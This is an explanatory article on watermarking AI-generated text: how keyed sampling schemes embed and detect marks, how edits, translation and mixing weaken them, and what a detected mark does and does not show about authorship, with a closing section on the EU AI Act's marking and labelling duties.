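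The weak point in this estimate is s, the detection rate. Susser and colleagues note that the provider both inserts and detects its mark, so detection is largely calibrated from the start. That is true for text as it leaves the model, but people then edit it. If the letter writers' edits cut the real detection rate to 50%, the detector would flag about 476 letters in 1,000, and an editor who still assumed 80% would estimate the share at 59% when it was 95%. Changes in the estimate over time are more reliable than its level, as long as people's editing habits stay roughly the same.

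### What AI use predicts about the writer

Readers often care about AI use mainly as a clue to something else, such as whether the writer checked the facts. When AI use is rare, it can be a good clue. Suppose an editor receives 1,000 letters, 20% of them from careless writers, and that 30% of the careless writers and 3% of the careful ones use AI. Then 60 AI letters come from careless writers and 24 from careful ones. If a mark identifies the AI letters perfectly, even an editor with no suspicion of AI itself would be right to think that a marked letter has a 71% chance of coming from a careless writer.

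If 98% of careless writers and 90% of careful ones use AI, the counts become 196 and 720. A marked letter then has a 21% chance of coming from a careless writer, compared with 20% for letters in general.

The likelihood ratio for an AI mark as evidence of carelessness is the rate of AI use among careless writers divided by the rate among careful ones. Once 90% of careful writers use AI, that ratio can't exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11, because the rate among careless writers can't exceed 100%. The mark is then at most weak evidence of carelessness. The editor's suspicion of marked text may have been sound when she formed it, but it becomes a prejudice as more careful writers use AI, even if everyone writes as carefully as before.

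Economists have studied a similar problem in hiring. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models applicants of high and low ability who send written work to an employer who can't see which of them used AI. AI saves the low-ability applicants more effort, which makes it easier for them to imitate the high-ability ones. In some outcomes both groups send the same work, so the employer learns nothing about ability from it and assesses everyone as an average applicant. Polished writing seems to have lost value as a clue in a similar way, since *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) and *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) both report that employers could learn less from applications as AI spread.

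That outcome isn't inevitable, even in theory. In Vaccari's model, harder evidence such as a supervised work trial can still separate the groups, and so can price competition between AI providers with the same technology. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) finds that there is always an outcome in which the work still sorts people by ability, although the most able may have to produce more to stand out. Neither result makes the mark more useful, because both rely on differences in what people submit, and nearly everyone's submission would carry the mark.

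The stronger objection to the selection argument is that careless and careful people may use AI differently. If 70% of careless writers and 20% of careful writers submit mostly generated letters, the overall share of such letters is still 30%, as in the earlier split of 5%, 65% and 30%. If the untouched letters also all come from careful writers, a mark raises the probability of carelessness from 20% to 42%, and the absence of a mark lowers it to 12%. The mark therefore keeps some value as a clue, provided that it picks out generation more often than editing and that wholesale generation remains more common among careless people. That pattern of behaviour could change as quickly as the first kind of AI use did.

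Some evidence suggests that readers respond to whether a label distinguishes anything. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles, attributed either to a person or to AI. The AI attribution lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles.

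Compulsory disclosure may be useful only for a limited time, for a related reason. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform that can require creators to declare AI use. The rule benefits the platform only while AI content is valuable but not dominant and the savings from using it are moderate. Beyond that point the platform does best to relax the rule, because audiences discount labelled work, which discourages creators from using a tool that has become good. This result depends on that discount and the cost of enforcement, not on the information in the label. Still, under both arguments labels are most valuable in the middle of the transition.

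### When a missing mark is informative

As the base rate rises, a missing mark becomes the surprising result. Benish measures the information from a single result by how far it shifts the probabilities, a quantity called relative entropy. For the editor's detector at a base rate of 10%, a mark gives 2.53 bits and a missing mark 0.07. At 95%, a mark gives 0.07 bits and a missing mark 0.22. The two are equal at a base rate of about 72%, and above that the editor learns more from a letter without a mark than from one with a mark.

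A missing mark gives the editor information but leaves her less certain than before she ran the test. If 95% of letters are AI-assisted, a missing mark lowers the probability that AI was used on this one to 79%, which is closer to 50%.

For a missing mark to make it more likely than not that a letter is untouched, the AI-touched letters that escape the detector have to be fewer than the untouched letters that it correctly leaves alone:

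π(1 − s) < (1 − π)(1 − a)

The rarer unassisted writing becomes, the higher a mark's detection rate must be before a missing mark can identify it. With a false positive rate of 1%, if 95% of texts are AI-assisted, the detection rate must exceed 94.8% for an unmarked text to be more likely unassisted than not. If 99% are AI-assisted, it must exceed 99%.

The detection rate in that condition covers all AI-touched text in circulation, so it is the product of three shares: the share of that text that comes from models that add a mark, the share of marks that survive until someone checks, and the share of surviving marks that the detector finds. Even with shares of 90%, 90% and 95%, the detection rate is only 77%.

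Marking of AI text is far from complete. OpenAI marks ChatGPT text by default only in the European Union, and Anthropic says that several of its older models may not mark text reliably when a developer changes the settings that control random word choice. Susser and colleagues expect gaps even if every major provider marks its text, because small or bespoke providers can leave their output unmarked.

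Marks are also easy to lose. In OpenAI's tests on 400-token texts, according to 樊, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. If 95% of texts involved AI, the probability that a text with no detected mark involved AI would be 61% at the original detection rate, 87% after the lighter editing, and 94% after the heavier editing, which is almost the same as the base rate.

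People would also have more reason to remove marks if readers began to reward their absence. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, a tool that claimed to strip the watermark had received more than 10,000 stars, or public bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub, though Nemecek and colleagues note that nobody had published evidence that it worked. Susser and colleagues think deliberate removal is more likely when platforms use marks to judge or ban individual texts than when they only count them. That seems right, and it means that a missing mark would become a less reliable signal if readers relied on it.

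Marks can't reliably reveal light editing, even if every provider marks everything and nobody tampers with it, because a model that changes three spellings has almost no word choices in which to leave a pattern. With the 5%, 65% and 30% shares, a missing mark lowers the probability of AI involvement only from 95% to 93%. If the mark on generated text is hard to lose, its absence can be good evidence that a model did not write most of the letter, but it can't show that the writer worked alone.

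Signed metadata could make readers suspicious of any text that arrives without a record of its origin. Susser and colleagues observe that this suspicion would be justified only if provenance tools covered all content, including what people make without AI, and every site that handled the content preserved the records. Otherwise, most texts without a record would be ordinary writing from people whose software never made one. A university that accepts essays only from its own writing software could meet these conditions, but a newspaper that takes letters by email could not, because a missing record might mean only that the writer had pasted her letter into the message.

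## How a watermark behaves when a model edits, translates or summarises

A detector can find a watermark only where the model had a choice of words and those words are still in their original order at the time of the test. The model has almost no choice when it corrects spelling, but it has one at nearly every word when it translates. Later rewriting by hand damages more of the watermark than the number of changed words suggests.

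### Keyed sampling step by step

SynthID-Text, which Google uses for Gemini and Anthropic has adapted for Claude, picks each token by a kind of knockout tournament. Dathathri and colleagues describe the steps:

1. The software feeds the secret key and the last four tokens into a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random but always comes out the same for the same input. This number is the seed.
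2. From the seed, the software computes several scores, each 0 or 1, for every token that might come next.
3. It draws a set of candidate tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word can enter more than once.
4. The candidates meet in pairs. In the first round, the candidate with the higher first score goes through, and chance settles a tie. The second round uses the second scores, and so on until one token is left, which goes into the text.

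Three rounds need eight candidates. The experiments used 30, which would need about a billion. With that many rounds, the software can calculate the winner's probabilities directly instead.

Suppose the model has written "The footbridge at Mill Lane" and gives "closed" and "shut" a 50% chance each. In a one-round tournament, the software draws two candidates. Half the time both are the same word, so the scores make no difference. If the seed gives "closed" a 1 and "shut" a 0, "closed" wins whenever the software draws it at least once, which happens 75% of the time. Other seeds favour "shut" or neither word, so across all seeds each word keeps its 50% chance.

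The detector needs the key and the text but not the model. For each token, it recomputes the seed from the previous four tokens and looks up that token's scores. It then averages the scores over the whole text. In unmarked text, a score is as likely to be 0 as 1, so the average is about 0.5. The average is higher in marked text, by an amount that depends on how freely the model could choose each token.

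That amount is easy to work out for the first round. If p is the probability of each possible next word, two random candidates differ with probability 1 − Σp². When they differ, the winner scores 1 three times out of four, because it scores 0 only if both candidates do. When they are the same, it scores 1 half the time. Therefore:

average first-round score = 1/2 + (1 − Σp²)/4

| What can come next | Average first-round score |
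|---|---|
| Only one word ("Mathematica" after "Principia") | 0.50 |
| One word at 98%, another at 2% | 0.51 |
| Two words at 50% each | 0.625 |
| Ten words at 10% each | 0.725 |

Later rounds add less because each one uses up some of the randomness. For "closed" and "shut", the average second-round score is about 0.61.

### The footbridge letter's five versions

To correct the spelling, the chatbot writes out the whole letter again, and each of its 66 words goes through the tournament. But the prompt contains the letter and tells the model to leave the wording alone, so the model gives the next word of the original a probability close to 100%. Nearly all the candidates are then the same word, and the average score stays at 0.5. Even the three corrections carry almost no watermark signal, because a misspelling like "Febuary" has only one correct form.

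When a model polishes a text, it leaves the watermark in the parts it rewords. "The council has yet to offer a reopening date" could have been "the council has not said when it will reopen", so the model had a choice of words there, but it had none with the name "Mill Lane". The mark gets stronger as the model rewords more of the text. *How good is post hoc watermarking with language model rephrasing* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) tests marking existing text by having models rephrase it. Wikipedia articles and books came out strongly marked with their meaning well preserved, but code was harder.

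The Polish translation is watermarked throughout, because the model chose every word. The mark is probably weaker than in free composition, since the letter fixes what each sentence has to convey and "twenty minutes" has few natural translations. The language also matters. Li Xiang told 樊 that textGrain's method should work in any language, but that settings tuned on English cannot simply be reused for Chinese, whose vocabulary and statistics differ. If the resident instead drafts her letter with Claude and a human translates it into Polish, the mark disappears, because the translator replaces the words Claude chose.

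The one-sentence summary is also entirely in the model's words, but it is only 20 words long. Full drafting gives the model the most freedom, because a one-line instruction leaves it to decide how to word the text and what happened, including whether to mention a daughter, a dog or a bicycle.

In all five cases the model writes out the whole finished text, so the four tokens before each word are the same when the detector recomputes the seed. Some writing tools instead insert single suggestions into the writer's own document. The tokens before a suggestion are then the writer's, and they usually differ from the ones the model had just produced. The detector computes the wrong seed for the first four tokens of each insertion, so a replacement of one or two words carries no usable mark.

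A text that passes through two models usually ends up with the second one's watermark. If the resident drafts the letter in ChatGPT and asks Claude to rewrite it thoroughly, Claude replaces most of the words that carried OpenAI's watermark. If Claude only proofreads the letter lightly, OpenAI's watermark stays largely intact and Claude adds almost none of its own.

### textGrain and predictable text

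If the key settled every choice, a chatbot would always give the same answer to the same question. SynthID-Text avoids this by leaving part of each choice to chance. OpenAI's textGrain controls that part explicitly with an entropy budget, which limits how much of each token's randomness the key can replace. In Li Xiang's simplified example, the key raises the chance of "warm" from 50% to 70%. This lowers the entropy of the choice from 1 bit to 0.88 bits, so the key has replaced about 12% of the randomness.

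The budget also limits the evidence. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), which presents a watermark from Meta, proves that if a scheme keeps the model's probabilities the same on average across keys, it can get no more evidence from a token than the entropy its key removes. Both textGrain and the standard version of SynthID-Text meet this condition. At 0.12 bits per choice, a likelihood ratio of 1,000, or about 10 bits, would take at least 84 choices like "warm" or "cold" on average. A word with no alternative has no entropy to remove, so it supplies no evidence under any of these schemes.

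OpenAI's detection rates of 80% at 200 tokens and 95% at 400 are for psychology passages. According to Rijo, OpenAI said the rates for mathematics were lower but gave no percentages in the text of its October 2026 announcement, and it planned to add details to its technical report in the following weeks.

Sander and colleagues measured how much lower. OpenAI had not released textGrain's code, so the researchers wrote their own version, whose settings may differ from OpenAI's. They tested it on open models at a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%.

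| Text | Length in tokens | Mark found |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday explanations, 9-billion-parameter model | 200 | 91% |
| The same, at a less random setting | 200 | 55% |
| The same, 27-billion-parameter model | 200 | 71% |
| Short programs | 256 | 46% |
| Competition mathematics | 256 | 3% |
| Competition mathematics | 2,048 | 38% |

A solution of about 1,500 words to a mathematics problem was therefore harder to identify than a paragraph about everyday life. Repetition also weakens detection in code. When the same few tokens recur, the seed recurs too, so the detector counts each combination of window and token only once. In the code tests, 11% of positions repeated an earlier window, compared with about 2% in long prose.

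The fall from 91% to 71% between two models of the same family fits the tendency of larger models to be more certain of the next word. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are probably much larger than either, though their providers can choose stronger settings. Other watermarks also have difficulty with predictable text. In *EntroBench*, Qin, Tu and colleagues compared eight methods on seven tasks at three levels of word-choice freedom and found that the methods struggled to perform consistently across the levels. Some researchers design watermarks for predictable text, including Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, which textGrain builds on.

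How a company runs its model can also weaken the watermark. To save time, many services let a small model draft the next few tokens and have the large model accept or replace them. When Sander and colleagues added this step, SynthID-Text's detection rate on 200-token explanations fell from 89% to 50%. For textGrain it fell from 89% to 67%, or to 84% with the method OpenAI recommends, which produces about 5% fewer tokens per round. Dathathri and colleagues offer one procedure that keeps SynthID-Text at full strength but may be slower, and another that keeps the speed but may weaken the watermark.

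### How mixing dilutes the mark

When a text mixes marked and unmarked words, the unmarked ones do more than fail to help. They add random variation to the average.

Suppose a text has n tokens, and a fraction f of them carry the mark. An unmarked token's score varies around its average with standard deviation σ. A marked token's score is higher by δ on average. Over the whole text, the mark then raises the total score by f × n × δ, while chance alone moves it up or down by about σ × √n. Dividing one by the other gives the strength of the signal:

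signal = f × √n × δ/σ

When f, the fraction of marked tokens, falls, √n must grow in proportion to 1/f to keep the signal the same, so n must grow in proportion to 1/f². If a test needs 200 tokens when all of them are marked, it needs 200 × 16 = 3,200 when a quarter are marked and 200 × 400 = 80,000 when 5% are. A text of 80,000 tokens is about 60,000 words, the length of a short novel. It would contain 4,000 marked tokens, twenty times as many as the test needs when every token is marked.

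The derivation assumes that every marked token carries the same average signal, that the scores are independent, and that the detector pools the whole text and weights all tokens equally. It also assumes that the words that seeded each marked token still precede it. If the marked tokens were all in one paragraph and someone knew which one, testing only that paragraph would require far less text.

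A better test based on the same scores can't avoid the 1/f² rule for textGrain. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, model human editing as a random mixture of marked and unmarked positions and calculate how much information a text holds about whether it is marked. Each position contributes an amount proportional to f². If the total is too small, no test based on the scores can reliably separate marked text from unmarked text.

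The rule also gives rough detection rates for the footbridge letter. OpenAI's 80% detection rate at 200 tokens corresponds to an average signal of about 3.2 standard deviations, where a threshold of 2.3 gives a 1% false positive rate. Scaling that signal by f and by the square root of the length gives the estimates below. They assume that the letter and its Polish version are each 88 tokens long. They also count every word the model changed as fully marked, which overstates the signal for spelling correction.

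| Use | Share of tokens marked | Chance of detection, letter as it is | Chance if the text were 20 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | at most 5% | about 1% | about 3% |
| Polishing | 50% | 10% | 99% |
| Translation | 100% | 41% | over 99% |
| Summary (27 tokens) | 100% | 12% | over 99% |
| Full drafting | 100% | 41% | over 99% |

The same scaling would predict 98% at 400 tokens, but OpenAI reports 95%, so real passages vary more than the formula allows. The differences in the table are large enough that this doesn't matter much. In a long enough document, half-rewritten and fully generated texts both give a clear result, while the proofread text gives about the same result as text that no model has touched.

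### Why light rewording does so much damage

When a person edits watermarked text, each change also affects how the detector scores the words that follow. Suppose Claude drafted the letter and the resident changes "closed" to "shut". The detector now scores a word that the model did not choose. It also computes the wrong seed for each of the next four tokens, because each seed depends on the four tokens before it. The substitution therefore destroys the evidence from five tokens.

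A position stays intact only if neither its token nor any token in the window before it has changed. Sander and colleagues calculate that if a share e of the tokens is substituted at random and the window has L tokens, about (1 − e)^(L+1) of the positions remain intact. SynthID-Text's experiments used a window of four, so five consecutive tokens must be unchanged. Changing 10% of the tokens leaves 59% of positions intact, and changing 25% leaves 24%. By the 1/f² rule, a text with 25% of its tokens changed would need to be about 18 times as long to give the same signal.

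How much of the watermark signal survives depends heavily on where the changes fall. If the resident rewrites the last quarter of a long text and leaves the rest alone, 75% of the positions remain intact and only a quarter of the signal is lost. Spreading the same number of changes over every sentence loses three quarters of it. Ordinary revision tends to spread changes out, replacing an adjective in one sentence and shortening a phrase in another.

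In OpenAI's synonym tests, detection fell from 92% to 66% when 10% of words were changed and to 17% when 25% were. With a window of four, the simple formula predicts 45% and 7%, lower than OpenAI found, and a shorter window would fit the figures better. OpenAI has published nothing to establish that textGrain uses the same window as SynthID-Text's experiments.

That is weak evidence about the window, however, because the formula also underestimates detection when the window is known. Sander and colleagues used a three-token window in their version of textGrain. For that window, the formula predicts that detection of 200-token answers falls from 91% to 43% when 10% of tokens are substituted, and to 10% when 20% are. They measured 63% and 24%. This is probably because some passages start with a much stronger mark than average and can lose a lot of it before the detector misses them. OpenAI's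 figures exceed the predictions by a similar margin, so they are compatible with a window of three or four.

A watermark can still be detected after a good deal of rewording if the text is long enough. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, found that after people had heavily paraphrased the text, a detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find the mark at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Their mark was an older type that changes the model's probabilities, which makes it easier to detect but can lower the quality of the writing. No mark now in use reliably withstands someone determined to remove it.

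A shorter window would help a watermark survive edits, since fewer tokens depend on each word. But short windows recur more often, and repeats give the detector no new evidence. Sander and colleagues instead combined keys with windows of two to ten tokens. Without edits, this mark was about as easy to detect as one with three-token windows. After 12% of the tokens had changed, it was detectable in 33% of 200-token answers, compared with 58% for the three-token windows.

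### What better detectors can recover

A detector can catch more watermarked text by giving less weight to predictable words, for which the writing model had few or no alternatives. It estimates how predictable each word was by running a second language model over the text. In tests by Sander and colleagues, this raised the detection rate for 200-token answers by 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the scheme and the model. For textGrain on the larger model, the rate rose from 71% to 84%.

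The method is unlikely to help much with proofread text, because the second model is given the finished letter but not the conversation that produced it. Without that conversation, "I would like a date, even a bad one" looks like a sentence that could have been worded many ways, so the second model gives its words full weight. But the chatbot had no freedom in choosing those words, because it was copying them.

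Another improvement is to test the whole spread of scores instead of their sum. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024) develops such a test, called Tr-GoF, for the Gumbel-max watermark. Aaronson says in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that he proposed this scheme at OpenAI in 2022 but never wrote it up as a paper. The key gives each candidate word a random number R between 0 and 1, and the software picks the word with the largest R^(1/p), where p is the word's probability. An unlikely word can win only if its R is extremely close to 1. Unlikely words are rarely picked in predictable text, but each one is strong evidence of the watermark.

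When a detector adds up all the scores, variation in the rest can hide those few extreme ones. Suppose 1,000 edited tokens have scores between 0 and 1. Without a watermark, about 10 should score above 0.99, give or take three. If 30 do, that count is more than six standard deviations above what chance would produce, but the plain average of all the scores is only about one standard deviation higher than expected. Real detectors give high scores extra weight, which would raise the difference to about three standard deviations. A test that compares the actual distribution of scores with the expected one still does better.

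Tr-GoF makes that comparison without knowing how much of the text people have edited or which probabilities the model used. The paper proves that Tr-GoF is optimal for the Gumbel-max mark when edits are substantial and the signal is fading, and that summing the scores is not. The advantage comes from predictable text, though. When the words are freely chosen and the only problem is dilution, the 1/f² rule applies to both Tr-GoF and the sum.

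A better detector helps textGrain less than it helps Gumbel-max. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee find that, given enough text, the plain sum can detect textGrain's default form wherever any test could. The sum's error rate falls more slowly than the best possible rate, and they propose a different test that closes this gap. The sum does well because textGrain lacks the rare, extreme scores that Tr-GoF exploits. For the same reason, as text becomes more predictable, the length needed for detection grows faster for textGrain than for Gumbel-max. If the combined chance of all words other than the most likely one halves, textGrain needs about four times as much text, while Gumbel-max with its best detector needs about twice as much.

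This weakness comes from a detail of how textGrain is built, not from preserving randomness. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee show this with a small example that preserves just as much randomness and remains detectable where textGrain does not. textGrain applies the key through a table with a fixed number of columns. A larger table would make the watermark easier to detect in predictable text, but it would take more computing for every token, and OpenAI would have to replace the sum with a test that can use the extra signal.

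## What a detected mark attests

A positive result from a watermark detector means that the words in a text agree with a provider's key more often than chance would explain. At most, it supports the conclusion that one of the provider's models probably chose some of the words. That conclusion assumes that the false positive rate is as low as the provider believes and that nobody has forged the mark, which people can do.

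A detector can flag a text when a chatbot wrote only part of it. Suppose a journalist reviews a chatbot in an 800-token article, and half of the article is quotes from the chatbot. By the dilution rule, the detector is about as likely to flag the article as it is to flag a 200-token passage written entirely by the chatbot, which is about 80% at OpenAI's rates. The flag would be correct even though the journalist wrote the other half.

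A detected mark links a watermark key only to the words on the page at the time of the test, not to the argument, the research or any earlier draft.

### What the providers say

Anthropic says its key can be used only to estimate "the likelihood this was partly written by Claude", and that the watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. On its help page, Anthropic says more cautiously that Claude "may have" processed marked content. People often give Claude material from elsewhere to translate or summarise, and they may then cut the result or combine it with other writing. Anthropic also warns that a missing mark does not rule out AI use.

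OpenAI makes a similarly narrow claim. Its detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, according to Rijo, and OpenAI cautions that good results under ideal conditions do not guarantee "reliable detection in everyday use".

Some early commentary overstated the watermark's sensitivity. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, reported that the watermark flags text Claude has only proofread. *Claude Leaves a Mark*, a note from the law firm Holland & Hart, warns that a brief sent to Claude solely for grammar may carry the same type of signature as one Claude drafted. That is right for a translation or a thorough restyling, but corrections alone change too few words to leave much of a watermark. If Claude changed 1% of the words in a 10,000-token brief, the earlier formula puts the chance of a flag below 2%, hardly more than for a brief no model had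 touched. If it reworded half of them, a flag would be nearly certain. A flag on a long brief is therefore good evidence that Claude did more than fix the grammar, but it doesn't show whether Claude drafted, reworded or translated the text.

### What does not follow

A detected mark is evidence that a model chose the words of a text, but many people will take it to mean that AI is the author. If Claude translates a chapter of Dickens into Polish, the chapter carries a full-strength mark because Claude chose every Polish word, but Dickens is still its author.

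The same example shows that a mark doesn't identify where the thinking came from. Holland & Hart tells lawyers that a mark can't establish who developed the argument, did the research or exercised legal judgment. A missing mark doesn't show that the thinking was the writer's own, either. If the footbridge resident asks Claude for the best arguments for reopening the bridge, closes the window and writes the letter herself, the letter has no mark even though the arguments are Claude's.

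A text is not more likely to be false just because it carries a mark. The mark is weakest in names, dates and numbers, which are often the words that make a sentence true or false. Both an invented daughter and an accurate, freely worded account of the detour may carry a mark. Someone who believes that AI text contains more errors could reasonably treat a mark as a reason to check the facts, but that belief would need its own evidence, and the facts would be worth checking anyway.

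A mark is also poor evidence that the writer hid something. Claude's watermark has no visible label and cannot be turned off, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out, so a writer who leaves it in has made no choice and may not know it is there. Concealment requires a rule or expectation of disclosure, knowledge that AI was involved, and silence about it. A mark is evidence only that AI was involved. Someone determined to hide AI use would have tried to remove the mark, so the writers whose text still has one will include many who had nothing to hide.

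A detected mark matters when the writer has denied using AI, but how seriously it conflicts with the denial depends on what the writer said. If the writer said "No AI touched this text", the claim is probably wrong. "I did not use AI" could still be true, because someone else may have used it on the text.

For the same reason, a mark doesn't show that a particular person used the tool. A newspaper's sub-editor might have Claude shorten the footbridge letter, and the printed version would then carry a mark although the resident had never opened a chatbot. Holland & Hart quote the attorney and engineer Mauro Messias, who points out that the legal AI products Harvey and Legora both run on Claude, so a lawyer may also leave Claude's mark without dealing with Anthropic. Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor its key contains anything that could identify a user, an organisation or a chat,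 and InfoQ (2026) gives the same account. A provider might be able to find the user by searching its stored conversations, but the evidence would then come from those conversations rather than the mark.

### A chain of custody

Real documents often pass through several people and several models. Suppose the resident turns her complaint into an article for a community newsletter. She writes about 600 words in English and asks Gemini to make them more persuasive. A friend asks Claude to translate the result into Polish, and a Polish neighbour then changes one word in ten.

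The table gives the approximate chance that each company's key would produce a flag after each step. It assumes that the article stays at 800 tokens and that both marks are as strong as OpenAI's is in English psychology passages, because Anthropic gave no detection rates when it announced its mark. Detection may be less reliable in Polish text.

| Step | Who chose most of the words now on the page | Google's key | Anthropic's key |
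|---|---|---|---|
| The resident's draft | The resident | 1% | 1% |
| Gemini's rewrite | Gemini | Over 99% | 1% |
| Claude's translation | Claude | 1% | Over 99% |
| The neighbour's revision | Claude | 1% | About 90% |

Only Anthropic's detector finds a mark in the final article. The translation removed Google's mark by replacing every word Gemini chose. A newsletter editor with access to Anthropic's detector would correctly conclude that Claude was probably involved. She would not learn that a resident wrote the original, that Gemini reshaped the argument, or that a neighbour corrected the Polish. An editor with access only to Google's detector would find no mark. If the neighbour had changed a quarter of the words instead of a tenth, Anthropic's detector would find its mark only about one time in five, although the formula behind these estimates tends to underestimate detection in edited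 text.

Each thorough rewrite makes the marks from earlier ones undetectable, so the order of the steps matters more than their number. If the friend had translated the article with a model that adds no mark, such as ChatGPT at its default setting outside the European Union, no key would detect a mark, even though two models had rewritten the article.

Two marks can also survive together. If Claude rewrote only the first half of Gemini's article, each key would flag the article about 80% of the time, and both would flag it about 64% of the time. Someone who saw both flags would know that two models had probably contributed, but not which came first or whether either had supplied the content.

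Adobe, which sells software to publishers and marketers, makes a similar argument using program code as its example. Code and other content go through several models and human edits before publication, so Adobe considers it more useful to ask who contributed, what changed and who is responsible. A record made at every step could answer those questions if everyone in the chain kept it, whereas a watermark contains no information about earlier versions.

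### Dependence on the key holder

Only the key holder, or someone it has authorised, can test for a watermark, so a reader who relies on a mark is trusting a company's statement that its key matched. The company decides who may request a test and what threshold counts as a match.

One reason to keep detectors private is that anyone with unlimited access could edit a text and retest it until the mark disappeared. Another is that anyone with the key could put the mark into text that no model wrote. OpenAI says it keeps its detector off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. That is sensible, but it leaves an imbalance, because a university might qualify for Anthropic's private preview while a student it accuses could not run the test independently.

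The main providers' arrangements in early December 2026 were as follows.

| Provider | Who can check for its text mark |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Eligible bodies such as regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, plus some companies checking their own Claude output |
| OpenAI | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves case by case |
| Google | Anyone can run the published SynthID-Text code with a key of their own, but that does not test for Gemini's mark |

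In November, Stellman (2026) pointed out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people could not test for Claude's mark. Criticism grew on 2 December, when the EU's marking duty began to apply to systems already on the market. Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule* that Aaronson, who proposed the approach behind Claude's mark, was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

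Access to detection may widen. Anthropic plans to open its detection service to more users over time, and OpenAI intends to release textGrain as open source, though checking ChatGPT's text would also require OpenAI's key. According to Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, 82 signatories of the EU's voluntary code agreed to build a detector. The code allows them to offer it as a public specification, software or an online service, free to users, according to the news-industry standards body IPTC. The duty to make watermark detection work across providers takes effect on 2 February 2027, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

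That duty addresses a problem that wider access alone would not solve. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that each run the same open model and mark its output with their own key. Someone who found a suspicious post would have to query a hundred detectors. Even among the big providers, one company's key covers only part of consumer use. MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* reports a second-quarter 2026 survey in which half of consumers used ChatGPT, about 40% used Gemini and about 10% used Claude.

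A single service that checked every key would be convenient but would raise more false alarms. If each of Hof's hundred detectors wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts, and their errors were independent, an unmarked text would have a 63% chance of matching at least one key. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,000 unmarked texts. At OpenAI's signal strength, that stricter threshold would cut the detection rate for 200-token passages from 80% to about 29%. The rate for 800-token passages would hardly change, so a shared service would work much better for articles than for social media posts.

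### How courts, schools and employers might treat a mark

Lawyers have given the most specific advice. The law firm Holland & Hart says a mark "could become an audit tool, but not an authorship test". Some American judges require lawyers to disclose any use of AI in filings. Others require a certificate that a person has verified the AI-generated material, or rely on Rule 11, the federal rule that holds lawyers responsible for what they file. A court that found a mark could ask whether the lawyer had followed the applicable rule. The firm advises lawyers to document how they used AI and to check every factual and legal statement, which would help them answer the court.

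A detected mark is a weak signal, but it is useful for prompting a question that other evidence can settle. This works best where the rule covers all AI use. Under a rule that concerns only verification, a mark is nearly irrelevant, because its presence or absence doesn't show whether the lawyer checked the brief.

Schools will find it harder. Suppose a school bans AI drafting but lets pupils translate their own work. A pupil who writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English has followed the rule, but the essay carries as strong a mark as one Claude wrote from scratch. Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false flag. If a pupil submits 20 unassisted essays a year to a detector with a 1% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false flag is 18%, so in a class of 30 such pupils the detector would wrongly flag five or six. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating,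 it's quiet efficiency*, an Australian academic's essay, warns that people may treat a mark as a clear sign of wrongdoing even where the writer had good reason to use AI. It adds that if detection becomes the accepted test, technically skilled users will find it even easier to escape suspicion.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release drafted by people could acquire an AI signature when a communications team has Claude clean it up or translate it. Information Age quotes analysts at the research firm Gartner who expect transparency rules to make it harder for workers to pass off AI text as their own, but also to push some towards AI tools their employers have not approved. If that happens, marks will turn up mostly on the work of employees who kept to the approved tools.

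### What a modest signal is good for

Bergmann thinks people are wrong to fear the watermark as a scarlet letter, since it can only be used to infer whether, or perhaps how much, Claude helped with a text. That describes the mark fairly, but whether it becomes a stigma depends on what readers infer from it, which no provider controls.

The better defence is that some users of the mark don't need any of the stronger claims. Researchers who count marks across a large collection, for example, don't need to know who wrote any particular text.

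Providers can also use detection themselves. A company that collects web pages to train its next model may want to leave out text that its current model wrote. If its detector wrongly flags 1% of 10 million unmarked pages, the company loses 100,000 usable pages, but nobody is accused of anything. The company also knows which key to try and can measure its error rate on as much text as it likes. Anthropic already gives some businesses that build products on Claude access to detection so that they can confirm that their own output carries the mark the law requires. They only need to know that a model whose provider holds the key probably chose some of the words.

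## Where the law separates assistance from generation

The provider of a chatbot has no legal duty to mark the footbridge letter after the chatbot corrects its spelling, but does have to mark a summary the chatbot writes of it. This distinction comes from Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, as interpreted in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are dated 20 July, thirteen days before the article took effect, and are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but until it does, regulators and companies have little else to work from.

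### Providers mark, deployers label

Two of the duties in Article 50 concern text. Article 50(2) applies to providers, the companies that develop an AI system or have one developed and offer it under their own name. They must mark its output in a form that software can read and give people a way to detect the mark. Article 50(4) applies to deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. If they publish AI text to inform the public on a matter of public interest, they must visibly label it as AI text. Anthropic is a provider, and a newspaper whose staff use Claude is a deployer.

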